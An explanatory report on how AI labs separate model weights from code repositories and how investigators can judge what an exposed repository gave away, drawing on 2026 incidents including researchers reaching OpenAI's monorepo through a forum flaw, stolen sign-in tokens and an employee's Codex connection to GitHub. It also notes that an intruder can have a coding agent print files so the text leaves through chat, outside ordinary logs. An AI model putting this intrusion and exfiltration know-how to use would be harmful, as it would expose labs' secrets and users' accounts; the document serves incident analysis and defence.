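# Model weights, training code and code repositories at AI labs: what an exposed repository gives away

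## What labs keep in code repositories and where they keep model weights

AI labs normally keep the weights of their large models outside their code repositories. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Labs store them separately both for security and because the tools programmers use to store and share code work badly with such large files. An outsider who gains access to a lab's code therefore usually does not get the weights, though exceptions include small models and careless uploads.

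Training starts from random numbers and adjusts them over many steps until the model predicts text well. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, described the resulting weights as "the numerical parameters often described as the model's brains". A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the training program saves during or after training. It often includes the data that the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) needs to resume. A weight store is the object storage (a network service that keeps files under unique names) or cluster file system where a lab keeps its checkpoints and finished weights.

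A source repository stores code and its full history. Most companies manage theirs with a program called Git, often through the hosting service GitHub. Some put most of their code into one large repository, called a monorepo. Labs' repositories include training code, the programs and settings that turn data and computing power into a model. Training code also contains many of a lab's algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished techniques or findings that make models better or cheaper to train or run.

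A lab can release either its model weights or its code and keep the other private. When OpenAI released the weights of two models in August 2025, the headline on Goldman's report said the company was still keeping its most valuable intellectual property "under wraps".

### What each store holds

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes nearly everything behind its Olmo language models, so outsiders can check where each piece sits. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025), the announcement of its latest family that November, has one link for the models and another for the code. The models are on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for download, and the code is on GitHub. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, break the release down further:

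| What | Name in Olmo 3 | Where Ai2 publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Training code for the base model | OLMo-core | GitHub |
| Training code for the later stages | Open Instruct | GitHub |
| Data code: processing, removing duplicates, mixing recipes | datamap-rs, duplodocus, dolma3 | GitHub |
| Evaluation code | OLMES, decon | GitHub |
| Training logs | one set per model | Weights & Biases, a logging service |
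| Training data | Dolma 3, Dolci | Hugging Face |
| Weights and intermediate checkpoints | Olmo 3 Base, Think, Instruct, RL-Zero | Hugging Face |

In a company with a monorepo, the code rows would be folders in one repository. As the data row shows, the code contains the recipe for the training text, but the text itself is stored elsewhere. The text for the first stage alone is about 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

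Ai2's training repository, *OLMo-core*, for example, has folders for the library's source code, tests and documentation, and a set of official training scripts, one per model size. The library contains the model definition, which fixes the shape of the network. For the larger Olmo 3, which has 32 billion parameters, or weights, the definition consists of a few figures, such as 64 layers and a width of 5,120, and the code that connects the layers. It doesn't include the learned values of the weights. The training loop passes batches of text through the model, measures the error and updates the weights. Configurations hold the settings for a run, which for the same model include batches of 8 million tokens, a warm-up of 2,000 steps and a peak learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁴.

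Code repositories also hold GPU kernels, small programs that each perform one operation very fast on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing. Ettinger and colleagues used custom kernels for attention, which lets each token draw on earlier ones, and for the layer that produces the model's output.

Some of the valuable information in a training repository is only a line or two in a settings file. For example, one option in Ai2's public training scripts switches most matrix multiplications from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which raised throughput on a 7-billion-parameter model from 10,000 to 13,000 tokens per second per GPU. A closed lab's algorithmic secrets can take the same form, and anyone who reads the repository can learn them without access to the weights.

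A lab that sells access to its models needs more code than Ai2 publishes. Serving code takes in requests, runs the model and returns its output. Deployment scripts start that software on the right machines and specify which weights to load.

The weight store holds what this code reads and writes. Ai2's *Olmo-3-1125-32B*, the page that documents the larger base model, lists eleven models in the release's core: two base models and, for each of three finished models, a version saved after each of three further training stages. Intermediate checkpoints are in addition to these. A commercial lab's store presumably also holds failed runs, the optimizer's data and unreleased models.

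### The path of one checkpoint

Many copies of a model exist before anyone starts using it. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 is a useful example because Ai2 has described most of its development.

During pretraining, the long first stage on general text, the current weights are in the memory of the training GPUs. Ettinger and colleagues ran this stage on 512 GPUs for about 9.5 days and then on 1,024 for another 35. Hardware fails during runs this long (their figures include the time for resuming after crashes), so the training program has to save its state at intervals. These saved states are called checkpoints, and OLMo-core writes them asynchronously. In the usual form of this technique, the program makes a temporary copy of the state in the ordinary memory of the GPUs' host machines, lets training continue, and writes that copy to storage in the background.

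The more often a lab saves checkpoints, the more storage it needs for weights. Ai2's *OLMo*, the code repository for its earlier models, points to checkpoints for at least every 1,000 training steps. For the larger Olmo 3, 1,024 GPUs processing 1,960 tokens per second each take about 4 seconds per batch of 8 million tokens. Saving every 1,000 steps would therefore add a checkpoint roughly once an hour.

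The checkpoint then goes to other machines. OLMo-core includes tools that convert a checkpoint from its own training format to the one Hugging Face's software reads, which creates another full copy. Evaluation machines load the checkpoint to run test questions. Evaluation took up a larger share of the computing in Olmo 3's later stages than in pretraining, partly because reasoning models write long answers.

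Labs can also merge checkpoints. For the second stage, Ai2 trained two versions of the larger model in parallel, on 512 GPUs each, and merged them into one set of weights. The final base model is a merger of four checkpoints. The original checkpoints remain after a merge until someone deletes them, and Ai2 published its intermediate checkpoints instead of deleting them.

Post-training starts from the base model and turns it from a text predictor into an assistant in several stages. For the first stage, Ai2 ran a sweep of four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs, for 36 hours. Each run loaded the same base weights and saved a different version of them. The team then spent about 12 hours evaluating and merging the results before settling on a checkpoint. Two more stages followed, the first of which also included a sweep.

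Ai2 uploads the finished weights for anyone to download, while a commercial lab copies them to its serving machines. The weights alone of a model with a trillion parameters at 2 bytes each fill the memory of 25 GPUs with 80 GB each. A service with many customers runs many such groups of GPUs, each with its own copy of the weights. Labs can also shrink the weights first. Ai2's page shows how to load Olmo 3 with 8-bit numbers, which halves the space the weights take up. A thief who took a reduced copy would still have a working model.

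The source repository holds the programs and often the address of the weights, but not the weights themselves. For example, Ai2's documentation for a later version of OLMo-core includes a command for continuing to train an older 32-billion-parameter model. The command specifies a script in the repository, a folder for new checkpoints, and the web address of the old checkpoint on a separate server. Someone reading a closed lab's code could expect to find many such addresses, but could download the weights only if the access controls on the weight store allowed it.

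### The sizes, and what Git does with large files

The size of a set of weights is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. Ettinger and colleagues trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, so each parameter takes 2 bytes. A trillion parameters would take 2 terabytes (TB) in this format.

A checkpoint from which training can resume is several times larger. In a common setup the program keeps, for every parameter, the 2-byte working value, a more precise 4-byte copy, and two running averages that the optimizer maintains, one of the recent gradients (the direction and size of recent corrections) and one of their squares, at 4 bytes each:

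2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per parameter

For a trillion parameters, that comes to 14 TB. The figure varies with the setup. For example, a lab can save only 12 bytes per parameter by recomputing the 2-byte value from the 4-byte one, and some optimizers keep less. The table shows totals at 14 and 12 bytes per parameter for the two Olmo 3 sizes and a trillion-parameter model. It also compares the size of the weights alone with GitHub's file limit for ordinary repositories, 100 MiB (about 105 megabytes).

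| Parameters | Weights alone, at 2 bytes | Resumable checkpoint, at 14 bytes | Weights as a multiple of GitHub's file limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 98 GB | about 130 |
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 448 GB | about 610 |
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 14 TB | about 19,000 |

GitHub warns users who add a file above 50 MiB and blocks files above 100 MiB. It recommends keeping whole repositories under 1 GB, and strongly recommends keeping them under 5 GB. Even 1 GB is ample for code, since it holds 25 million lines of plain text at 40 characters each. The weights of a trillion-parameter model are 400 times the 5 GB limit. A second GitHub page, *Repository limits*, gives a looser limit of 10 GB for the compressed repository but caps a single upload at 2 GB. GitHub also advises developers to store program-generated files outside Git, "such as in object storage", and this advice covers model checkpoints.

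The limits reflect how Git works. When a developer makes a working copy of a repository, called a clone, Git downloads every version of every file. Source code takes up little space because Git compresses text well and successive versions differ by a few lines. Weights compress poorly because the numbers look close to random, and training changes nearly all of them between one checkpoint and the next. Ten versions of a 2 TB model would put about 20 TB on the laptop of every engineer who cloned the monorepo.

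Real projects keep far more than ten checkpoints. Groeneveld, Beltagy, Walsh and colleagues (2024, *OLMo*) released more than 500 intermediate checkpoints for the first OLMo models. Five hundred copies of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 7 TB at 2 bytes per parameter. The larger Olmo 3 was pretrained for roughly 690,000 steps (5.5 trillion tokens in batches of 8 million). Saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps would take about 44 TB, or about 300 TB with the optimizer's data.

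Deleting a file does not shrink a Git repository's history. *Maintenance and Data Recovery*, a chapter of Git's handbook, demonstrates this on a toy repository of about 2 kilobytes. The writer adds a 5-megabyte archive and deletes it in the next commit (a saved set of changes), but the repository still takes up almost 5 megabytes, and everyone who clones it will download the archive. Removing the archive requires rewriting every commit from the one that added it onward, clearing Git's references to the old commits, and repacking what remains.

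It is still possible to put large weights on GitHub. Someone could split the 2 TB of a trillion-parameter model into about 19,000 pieces that each fit within the 100 MiB file limit. Git Large File Storage (Git LFS) is an official way around that limit. According to GitHub's *About Git Large File Storage*, the repository then contains only a pointer, a few lines of text with the file's size and a unique identifier, while the file itself sits on a separate server. GitHub accepts files of up to 5 GB this way on its largest plan, so 400 of them would hold the model. If a company runs GitHub's software on its own servers, an administrator can also change the 100 MiB limit, according to GitHub. The size of large weights is therefore a strong reason to expect none in a code repository, but it doesn't prove that any particular repository has none.

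### The other meaning of "repository"

Hugging Face also uses the word "repository" for places that mainly hold weights. Its vocabulary comes from Git, which adds to the confusion. On Ai2's page for the larger Olmo 3, the instructions for fetching an earlier checkpoint are to name a "revision", such as the one for step 10,000 of the first stage. To see all the checkpoints, readers call a function with "repo" in its name and get back a list of "branches". Each of these branches is a complete set of weights, 64 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, whereas a branch in a code repository is a line of development.

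On the same page, under the heading "Repositories", Ai2 lists three GitHub addresses that lead to code. Olmo 3 is public, but if it were private, "an intruder copied the Olmo 3 repository" could mean that the intruder took some Python files or the entire model. When an incident notice mentions private repositories, it probably means weights if they were on Hugging Face and code if they were on GitHub.

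### When weights do sit among the code

Small models are the clearest exception. At 2 bytes per parameter, GitHub's 100 MiB limit allows about 52 million parameters. No modern chatbot is that small, but many useful components are, such as a classifier that filters training text or flags abusive requests. Developers have some reason to keep such a model in the same repository as the program that uses it.

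Adapters are also small enough to fit in a code repository. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a large model without changing the model's own weights. A common design adds the product of two thin matrices to one of the model's big matrices. In the larger Olmo 3, each layer has a matrix of 5,120 by 5,120 numbers, about 26 million, for one part of the attention operation. Two thin matrices of 5,120 × 16 numbers each have 163,840 in total. Over 64 layers that makes about 10.5 million numbers, or 21 megabytes at 2 bytes each, and GitHub would accept the file without a warning. An adapter does nothing without its base model, but if the base model is public, the adapter may be the only part the lab had to protect.

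A model file in a code repository may be there only for testing. Programmers check that their code can save and load a model by running it on a tiny one, often with random values, and they may keep that file with the tests. It can be mistaken for a real checkpoint because the two may share a file extension, but it gives an outsider no part of the trained model.

Weights can also end up in a repository by mistake, such as when an engineer adds a checkpoint folder along with a day's code changes. GitHub's own service blocks files larger than 100 MiB but accepts smaller ones, and a company's own server may have a higher limit or practically none. If the engineer then deletes the folder, the weights remain in the repository's history, as the archive did in the handbook's toy example, and someone who checks only the current files will not find them.

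Git LFS and GitHub releases are harder to classify. Git LFS keeps a pointer in the repository and the weights outside it, but an ordinary clone fetches both if the user has permission. GitHub also lets developers attach large files to a "release", a packaged version of the software, with no limit on their total size. These files appear on the repository's web page, but a clone does not download them. A clone can also omit files that are in the repository's history. GitLab's *Use partial clones to reduce clone size* describes a Git feature that skips files above a chosen size. The amount of data an intruder cloned is therefore not a reliable measure of what the repository held.

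### The evidence on closed labs

There is less evidence of how the companies with the most valuable models divide their files than there is for Ai2, an open lab working at a scale of tens of billions of parameters. The most direct evidence came after outside researchers gained access to OpenAI's monorepo in July 2026. People familiar with the company's architecture said the monorepo contains algorithmic secrets and "isn't thought to contain the model weights", according to *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint.

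The claim is cautiously worded and comes from unnamed people, so it would be weak evidence on its own, but the arithmetic supports it. The trillions of numbers mentioned in the story would take up at least 4 TB at 2 bytes each, which is at least 800 times the repository size that GitHub strongly recommends staying under. Keeping that much data in a monorepo that engineers clone every day would take deliberate effort and make little sense. Neither the unnamed sources nor the arithmetic can rule out smaller files somewhere in the history, such as an adapter, a small classifier or an old checkpoint of a minor model.

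## How to tell what an exposed repository contained

Someone judging an exposure has to find out which repositories the intruder could reach, whether the intruder could change them or only read them, which files the logs record as opened or copied, how much data the intruder took, which credentials it contained, and who confirmed each answer. The intruder's reach and permissions set an upper limit on the loss. The logs and the amount of data taken usually lower that limit. Credentials can raise it again, because one key may open a store that holds far more than the repository did.

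The July 2026 access to OpenAI's monorepo is a good example because both the intruders and the company have described it.

### Hacktron's route to the monorepo

In *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini of Hacktron, a startup that tests software for security flaws, describe their intrusion into OpenAI. They used a flaw in the third-party software behind OpenAI's public help forum to take control of the forum and obtain users' sign-in tokens, the strings that keep a person logged in. The tokens had broader permissions than a forum needs and also gave access to the same users' accounts on ChatGPT and on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Some of these users were OpenAI employees, and one employee had connected Codex to the company's GitHub.

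According to the researchers' timeline, they had control of the forum by about 06:00 UTC on July 25. They sent OpenAI a first report between 08:00 and 10:00 through its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Between 13:30 and 15:30, they entered employee accounts and opened a harmless pull request (a suggested change to the code) in the monorepo, then stopped. OpenAI confirmed a fix at 22:49, about 14 hours after the first report.

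On September 1 OpenAI paid a $6,500 bounty. It added that the award was for the flaw on OpenAI's side, and that its program excluded testing of the forum itself.

### Which repositories were within reach

An intruder who takes over an account gets its permissions and those of any service the owner has connected to it. rootxharsh and colleagues wrote that they could reach "internal OpenAI repositories" and named one, openai/openai. They had compromised several employees' accounts, so they could reach everything that any of those employees' Codex connections could open.

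The number of exposed repositories is a poor measure of loss when one of them is a monorepo. Plumb points out in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (2026) that monorepos don't isolate projects the way separate repositories do. Someone who can read a single company-wide repository can therefore see more than someone who can read several hundred small ones.

The pull request's number, 1,186,742, gives a rough idea of the repository's scale. GitHub numbers a repository's pull requests and issues (reports of bugs and tasks) in one sequence, so there had been nearly 1.2 million of them before this one. That many is much more plausible in a company's main working repository than in a side project. This supports the claim by unnamed people in the Wall Street Journal story that the monorepo is a large store of algorithmic secrets, but it doesn't show which projects the monorepo contains.

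The accounts gave access to more than code. According to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, the researchers could see users' ChatGPT conversations and could have gone on to connected apps such as Slack and email. Engineers presumably discuss their techniques and paste code in all of these places, so an investigation limited to GitHub could miss an algorithmic secret that leaked through a chat.

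### Reading, proposing and merging

GitHub separates permission to read code from permission to change it. A pull request falls between the two because it proposes a change to the people responsible for the code, but the main version doesn't change until someone merges it. An intruder who can also merge changes can plant code that the company then runs.

Hacktron's pull request concerned a documentation file. Mint reported that the researchers had the chatbot suggest adding the words "Hacktron AI Team PoC" (proof of concept) and a link to two of the researchers' accounts on X. Nobody at OpenAI accepted the change. The researchers showed that they could read the repository and propose changes to it, but they did not try to merge anything.

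A pull request alone doesn't show whether the account had write permission. On GitHub, a user can propose a change from a branch inside the repository, which requires write permission, or from a separate copy, which requires only read permission. Even a user with write permission may need a colleague's approval before a change reaches the main version. OpenAI could check the account's settings to find out which permission it had.

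Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* credited the researchers with "the ability to compromise private software repositories", but an unaccepted edit to a documentation file is not enough to prove that.

### What the logs can show

A company needs logs to find out what an intruder actually read, because permissions show only what the intruder could have read. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that its review of GitHub had found "limited reads" of private-repository metadata and code changes, according to Mint. Metadata is information about the code, such as repository names, the titles of changes and who made them. "Code changes" could mean that someone viewed records of past changes, which normally display the altered lines and a few lines around them. In that case, the researchers' session displayed at least some source code.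 The term could also refer only to the change that Hacktron proposed, in which case the session may have shown nothing beyond a documentation file.

Most of the apparent conflict between OpenAI's finding of "limited reads" and other reports disappears when we separate what the account could open from what the researchers opened. TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours* said the researchers had "full repo access", which describes their permissions and is consistent with limited reads. Digital Trends' *Experts used AI to break into OpenAI*, which relayed reporting by the Washington Post, described access to parts of the company's internal code. But Tom's Hardware reported that the researchers neither studied nor downloaded source code, and Plumb reported that they stopped short of reading it.

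A coding agent like Codex makes the logs harder to interpret. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in March that Codex runs each task in a managed container, an isolated working environment that clones the repository and signs in to GitHub with a short-lived token. A log may therefore record a complete clone even if the person instructing Codex saw only one file, because the copy went to the container, not to that person's computer.

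An intruder can ask an AI agent to print or summarize files. GitHub's log then records ordinary activity by the agent, while the text leaves the company in a chat reply. Investigators need the record of the agent's session as well as GitHub's log to know what left.

They also need to search the right period. Hacktron's researchers used employee accounts for at most two hours, but the weakness was there before they arrived and for up to seven hours after they stopped. According to rootxharsh and colleagues, it put at risk the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of anyone who logged in to the forum. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, reported that the flaw came from an image-processing tool whose developers had fixed it about a year earlier, but that the forum software had not adopted the fix. The forum may therefore have been vulnerable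 for many months.

A review of Hacktron's two hours can show only what Hacktron did. That doesn't mean anyone else used the same route, but to rule it out, OpenAI would have to check every employee account whose owner had logged in to the forum, as far back as its logs go. Other routes may also have existed. Mint reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in September that the company had put a quarter of its production engineers on defense after this intrusion and the Hugging Face attack. He said they had found and fixed "a number of serious issues".

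The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing happened. Hacktron's researchers tested related flaws at several companies over two months. According to TechRadar, they said they had sent thousands of images and repeatedly crashed the companies' image processors, but knew of no company except Shopify that had noticed. Reads in a code repository may be easier to detect than crashes on an image server, but only if someone has set up detection beforehand.

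### How large the haul was

Hacktron is not known to have kept any of OpenAI's code, so there is no copied data to measure, but the two hours it had allow a rough check of whether it could have taken a large model. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters takes up 2.1 TB at 2 bytes per parameter. Copying that much in two hours would require a sustained rate of about 290 MB per second, through an interface built for giving instructions to a coding agent. Even if the monorepo had contained such a model, the researchers very probably could not have copied it that afternoon.

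Mistral, a French AI company, is a better case for judging contents by size. In May 2026 a seller offered about 450 of its repositories, 5 GB in total, for $25,000. Mistral denied that the incident had affected its core repositories. The material was on sale again in September.

The size test works out the largest model that could fit in the haul:

most parameters that fit = size of the haul in bytes ÷ bytes per parameter

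For 5 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, that comes to 2.5 billion parameters. A model of 1.05 trillion parameters needs 420 times as much space as the seller was offering. Labs can store weights with fewer bits, so the calculation should also cover smaller formats:

| Number format | Bytes per parameter | Parameters that fit in 5 GB | Space for 1.05 trillion parameters | Multiple of the 5 GB haul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
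| 16-bit | 2 | 2.5 billion | 2.1 TB | 420 |
| 8-bit | 1 | 5 billion | 1.05 TB | 210 |
| 4-bit | 0.5 | 10 billion | 525 GB | 105 |

Even at one bit per parameter, the model would take up about 131 GB, 26 times the size of the haul. Ordinary file compression wouldn't shrink it to 5 GB, because weights compress poorly. If the 5 GB figure is right, the haul did not include a model of this size.

The 5 GB could have included a small model. A model with 2 billion parameters takes up 4 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, which would leave 1 GB for code. A 7-billion-parameter model would also fit, because it takes up 3.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter. So would a small classifier, or more than 200 adapters of the 21 MB size worked out earlier. The 450 repositories average about 11 MB each, which is consistent with ordinary code, but 449 small repositories and one that holds a 3 GB model could produce the same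 average.

The test also depends on where the size figure comes from. A seller's figure covers what is for sale, and the intruder may have taken more. A figure from the company's network logs is better, as long as the logs cover every route out of the network and the whole period of the intrusion. Neither figure includes weights that an intruder reached later using an address or key found in the code.

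The repositories' owner can do much better than the size test. Git can list every object in a repository's history with its size, including deleted files. Mistral could search all 450 repositories for files above, say, 10 MB and identify each one. It would have to search separately for Git LFS pointers.

Mistral's denial and the seller's claim can both be true, because a company can lose hundreds of repositories of demonstrations, customer tools and public client libraries without losing its training code. Whether that happened here depends on what Mistral counts as core, and an outsider can't tell from the number of repositories. The asking price was about $56 per repository. A seller who knew that the files included the weights of a leading model would presumably have asked for far more, although sellers of stolen data don't always know what they have.

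The second offer in September is not independent evidence about the contents. The files may have gone unsold in May, a buyer may have resold them, or the same seller may have been selling more copies. But the offer shows that the exposure had not ended after four months, because Mistral couldn't recall the copies even if it closed the route by which the files left.

### Which credentials were in it

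A credential is a password, key or token that lets a person or program into another system. It can be as short as a few dozen characters, so the amount of data taken doesn't show whether it includes one.

In May 2026, two months before Hacktron's intrusion, attackers compromised TanStack, a widely used open-source library, and through it affected two employee devices in OpenAI's corporate environment. In a supply-chain attack like this one, an attacker tampers with a component that many other companies build into their software. According to Reuters' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library* (2026), OpenAI said the attackers had taken "limited credential material" from a limited set of code repositories and that the incident had affected no other information or code.

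OpenAI stated as fact that the attackers had affected no other information or code in those repositories, but it said only that it had found no evidence that its user data, production systems or intellectual property were compromised. The strength of that second claim depends on how thoroughly the company searched and what its logs recorded.

The TanStack loss was probably tiny by volume, but its seriousness depends on what the stolen credentials gave access to, which Reuters' report did not cover. A company would list every credential in the affected repositories, including those that engineers had deleted from the current files. It would work out what each one gave access to, revoke it, and check the logs of those systems for the time between the theft and the revocation. If any credential gave access to the weight store, the company would have to investigate a possible theft of weights,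 even if the repositories held no weights.

In the Hacktron case, OpenAI told CBS News that it had revoked the affected tokens and sessions and narrowed the permissions on forum sign-in tokens. Those steps dealt with the credentials that had let the researchers in, but not with any keys engineers may have left in the monorepo. Whether OpenAI needed to replace those keys too depends on what the "limited reads" included and whether anyone other than Hacktron had used the same route.

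### Who vouches for each claim

Hacktron and OpenAI both describe broad access and little use of it. Hacktron knows directly what its researchers did, and OpenAI has the GitHub logs. Their agreement makes the account more credible because Hacktron, which sells security testing and gains from publicity, would have benefited from a more dramatic story, while OpenAI had an interest in a less dramatic one. The agreement is weaker evidence about whether anyone read source code, because on that question their interests align. Researchers who admitted to reading a company's secrets could lose their bounty and face legal trouble.

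Digital Trends reported that Fabian Faessler of Hacktron said OpenAI's chief information security officer had called the researchers unprofessional and later apologized. OpenAI afterwards took Hacktron on as a partner. In *Partnering with OpenAI*, Hacktron's chief executive, Zhang, announced that its researchers would work with OpenAI's engineers to test connections with third-party services. Hacktron's later statements about OpenAI's security therefore come from a business partner.

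Hacktron can't confirm what the monorepo contained, because its researchers deliberately didn't look. According to Mint, they told the Wall Street Journal that they couldn't say for certain what OpenAI used the repository for. OpenAI's statements to the newspaper and to CBS News cover the access, the reads and the fix, but not whether the repository held weights. The unnamed people said it isn't thought to hold any, and the arithmetic on file sizes supports this. A statement from OpenAI about the largest files in the repository's history would be much stronger evidence.

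Hacktron's *Media*, the company's list of its press coverage, has more than twenty items between September 17 and 22, 2026. The number adds little evidence, because the reports discussed here rely mostly on the same few sources: Hacktron's post and interviews, OpenAI's statements, and the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources. Details also changed as outlets repeated them. TechRadar quoted the researchers as saying that two months of research on several companies cost under $3,000 in AI usage. Digital Trends gave roughly the same sum as the cost of breaking into OpenAI.

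Sources disagree even on the month in which the researchers accessed OpenAI's files. Deutscher dated their first attempt to June 23 and wrote that the files had been accessible until June 24. The timeline by rootxharsh and colleagues dates the access to July 25, as does Tom's Hardware, and CBS News dates it to late July. The June dates must be wrong. Deutscher also reported that the researchers couldn't get their attack to work on OpenAI's forum until Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, and 李 dates that release to July 24 in *用魔法打败魔法，OpenAI被Claude“黑了”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. An investigator who searched only the June logs would find no trace of Hacktron and might conclude that nothing had happened.

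A smaller disagreement is over when the forum software was fixed. According to Mint, its maker, Discourse, said it fixed the flaw on July 25, the day it learned of it. In Hacktron's timeline, Discourse replied on July 26 and had a fix ready on July 27. One date may refer to the forums Discourse runs itself and the other to the software it distributes. OpenAI's own fix matters more for the monorepo because it stopped forum tokens from opening employees' accounts.

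### When the code is public

In spring 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding program. Anyone with a copy can check the contents without taking anyone's word for them. The code was about 512,000 lines long. At 40 characters per line, that is about 20 MB of text, enough space for 10 million parameters at 2 bytes each. The kind of language model Claude Code relies on is too large to fit in that space.

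The type of program also suggests that the exposed code didn't include model weights or training code. Claude Code is a client, which runs on the customer's computer and sends requests to a model on a server. A client doesn't need the training code, and a company has no reason to include the weights, since every customer would then have them. A client's source code can show how the product gives the model instructions, runs commands and handles files. This exposure was wider than Hacktron's, but it involved a different kind of code.

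Questions about access are also simpler when the code was published. Anyone could read it, but downloading it gave nobody permission to change Anthropic's repositories. Nobody can tell from logs who has a copy, because people soon mirrored the code (put up copies elsewhere), and downloads from a mirror leave no trace at Anthropic. Others rewrote the program, and a rewrite can carry over the design without containing the original text, so removing every exact copy would not undo the loss.

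The table compares the four cases.

| Case | Type of code | Access | Size | Evidence on weights | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hacktron, July 2026 | Company monorepo with algorithmic secrets, according to unnamed sources | Could read files and propose changes; did not test merging | No known haul; OpenAI found "limited reads" | Unnamed sources did not think it held any | Fix in about 14 hours; tokens revoked; $6,500 bounty |
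| Mistral, May and September 2026 | About 450 repositories; none of the core ones, according to Mistral | Seller claimed to have copies | 5 GB | Too small for a model of 1.05 trillion parameters; could hold a small model or adapters | On sale for $25,000 in May and on sale again in September |
| OpenAI and TanStack, May 2026 | Limited set of repositories, after an attack that affected two employee devices | Attackers took credentials; no other code affected, according to OpenAI | "Limited credential material" | OpenAI found no evidence of compromised intellectual property | OpenAI isolated the affected systems |
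| Claude Code, spring 2026 | Client program | Anyone could read and copy it; no permission to change Anthropic's repositories | About 512,000 lines, or roughly 20 MB | Far too small for a large language model; the client calls a model on a server | Mirrors and rewrites |

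## What a competitor learns from training code

Training code can show a competitor how to train a similar model with fewer chips and which experiments to skip. The code doesn't provide the chips, the training text or the finished weights. Serving code reveals less about how a lab trains its models, and client programs such as Claude Code reveal very little.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published many techniques of the kind that closed labs keep secret. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the company trained a model with 671 billion parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers a larger successor and adds detail on long texts, reinforcement learning and training failures.

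### Less arithmetic per token

In an ordinary, or dense, language model, every weight takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of the network into small blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token. The arithmetic per token is roughly proportional to the number of weights in use:

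37 billion ÷ 671 billion ≈ 5.5%

DeepSeek-V3 therefore does about 5.5% as much arithmetic per token as a dense model of the same size. V4-Pro, the largest V4 model, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token, so its share is 3.1%. These figures overstate the saving at equal quality, because a dense model of the same size would presumably perform better. The whole model still has to fit in memory.

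The general idea is public, but a competitor also needs a router that works. If the router keeps choosing the same experts, the GPUs that hold the others sit idle. The usual remedy is to penalize uneven use during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small bias to each expert's score when the router chooses experts. After every training step, the program lowers the bias for overloaded experts and raises it for underloaded ones. This takes a few lines of code and one setting, the size of the adjustment, which was 0.001 for V4.

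Attention takes more compute and memory on long texts because each new token draws on all the earlier ones, and the model has to store a record of each. DeepSeek's V3 compresses each record, and V4 also merges the records of neighboring tokens. In V4-Pro, some layers merge every 4 tokens into one entry, then use a scoring step that takes little compute to select 1,024 entries (out of 250,000 for a text of one million tokens). Others merge every 128 tokens and use all the resulting entries (about 7,800 for the same text). Both types also use the latest 128 tokens without compression. DeepSeek estimates that at one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the storage that its predecessor V3.2 needed.

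Low-precision arithmetic speeds up training because chips can multiply and move numbers faster when they have fewer bits. DeepSeek ran most of V3's matrix multiplications in an 8-bit format, which in theory doubles their speed compared with 16 bits. The gain for a whole training program is smaller. For example, the 8-bit option in Ai2's scripts gives a 30% speedup.

A competitor who knew only that DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers would still have to solve at least two problems that *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes:

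- An 8-bit format covers a narrow range, so a program has to scale numbers to fit. If it scales a large group together, one unusually large value can ruin the precision of the rest. DeepSeek scaled the model's intermediate values in groups of 128 and its weights in blocks of 128 by 128.
- The H800, the Nvidia chip that DeepSeek used, kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%. DeepSeek's code moved the partial sums to a more precise format after every 128 elements.

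With both changes, the training loss (a measure of prediction error) stayed within 0.25% of that of 16-bit training. DeepSeek checked this on a 16-billion-parameter model over 1.33 trillion tokens and a 230-billion-parameter model over about 0.9 trillion.

### Learning more from each token

A better optimizer saves computation if the model reaches the same quality in fewer steps. AdamW, a standard optimizer, adjusts each weight using running averages of that weight's own gradients. DeepSeek trained most of V4 with Muon, a newer optimizer that treats each matrix of weights as a whole and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate. The company credits Muon with faster and more stable training but doesn't quantify the gain. Its version of Muon repeats a short formula ten times at every step, and anyone who can read the code can copy the formula's six coefficients, three for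 the first eight rounds and a different three for the last two.

The learning rate sets the size of each correction. If it is too high, training can diverge, meaning the error grows instead of shrinking. If it is too low, the model learns less from the same text. For V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, DeepSeek raised the rate over the first 2,000 steps, held it at 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ for most of the run and cut it to a tenth of that near the end.

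Labs don't have the compute to try many learning rates on their largest models, so they use scaling-law fits. They train many small models, fit a formula to the results and use it to predict the best settings, or the likely loss, for a large one. *Predictable Scale* (2025) fits the best learning rate and batch size using models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) does the same with models of about 5 and 10 billion parameters, trained on 100 to 600 billion tokens each. It reports finding only one public report with an explicit formula for the best learning rate, on a model called Laguna.

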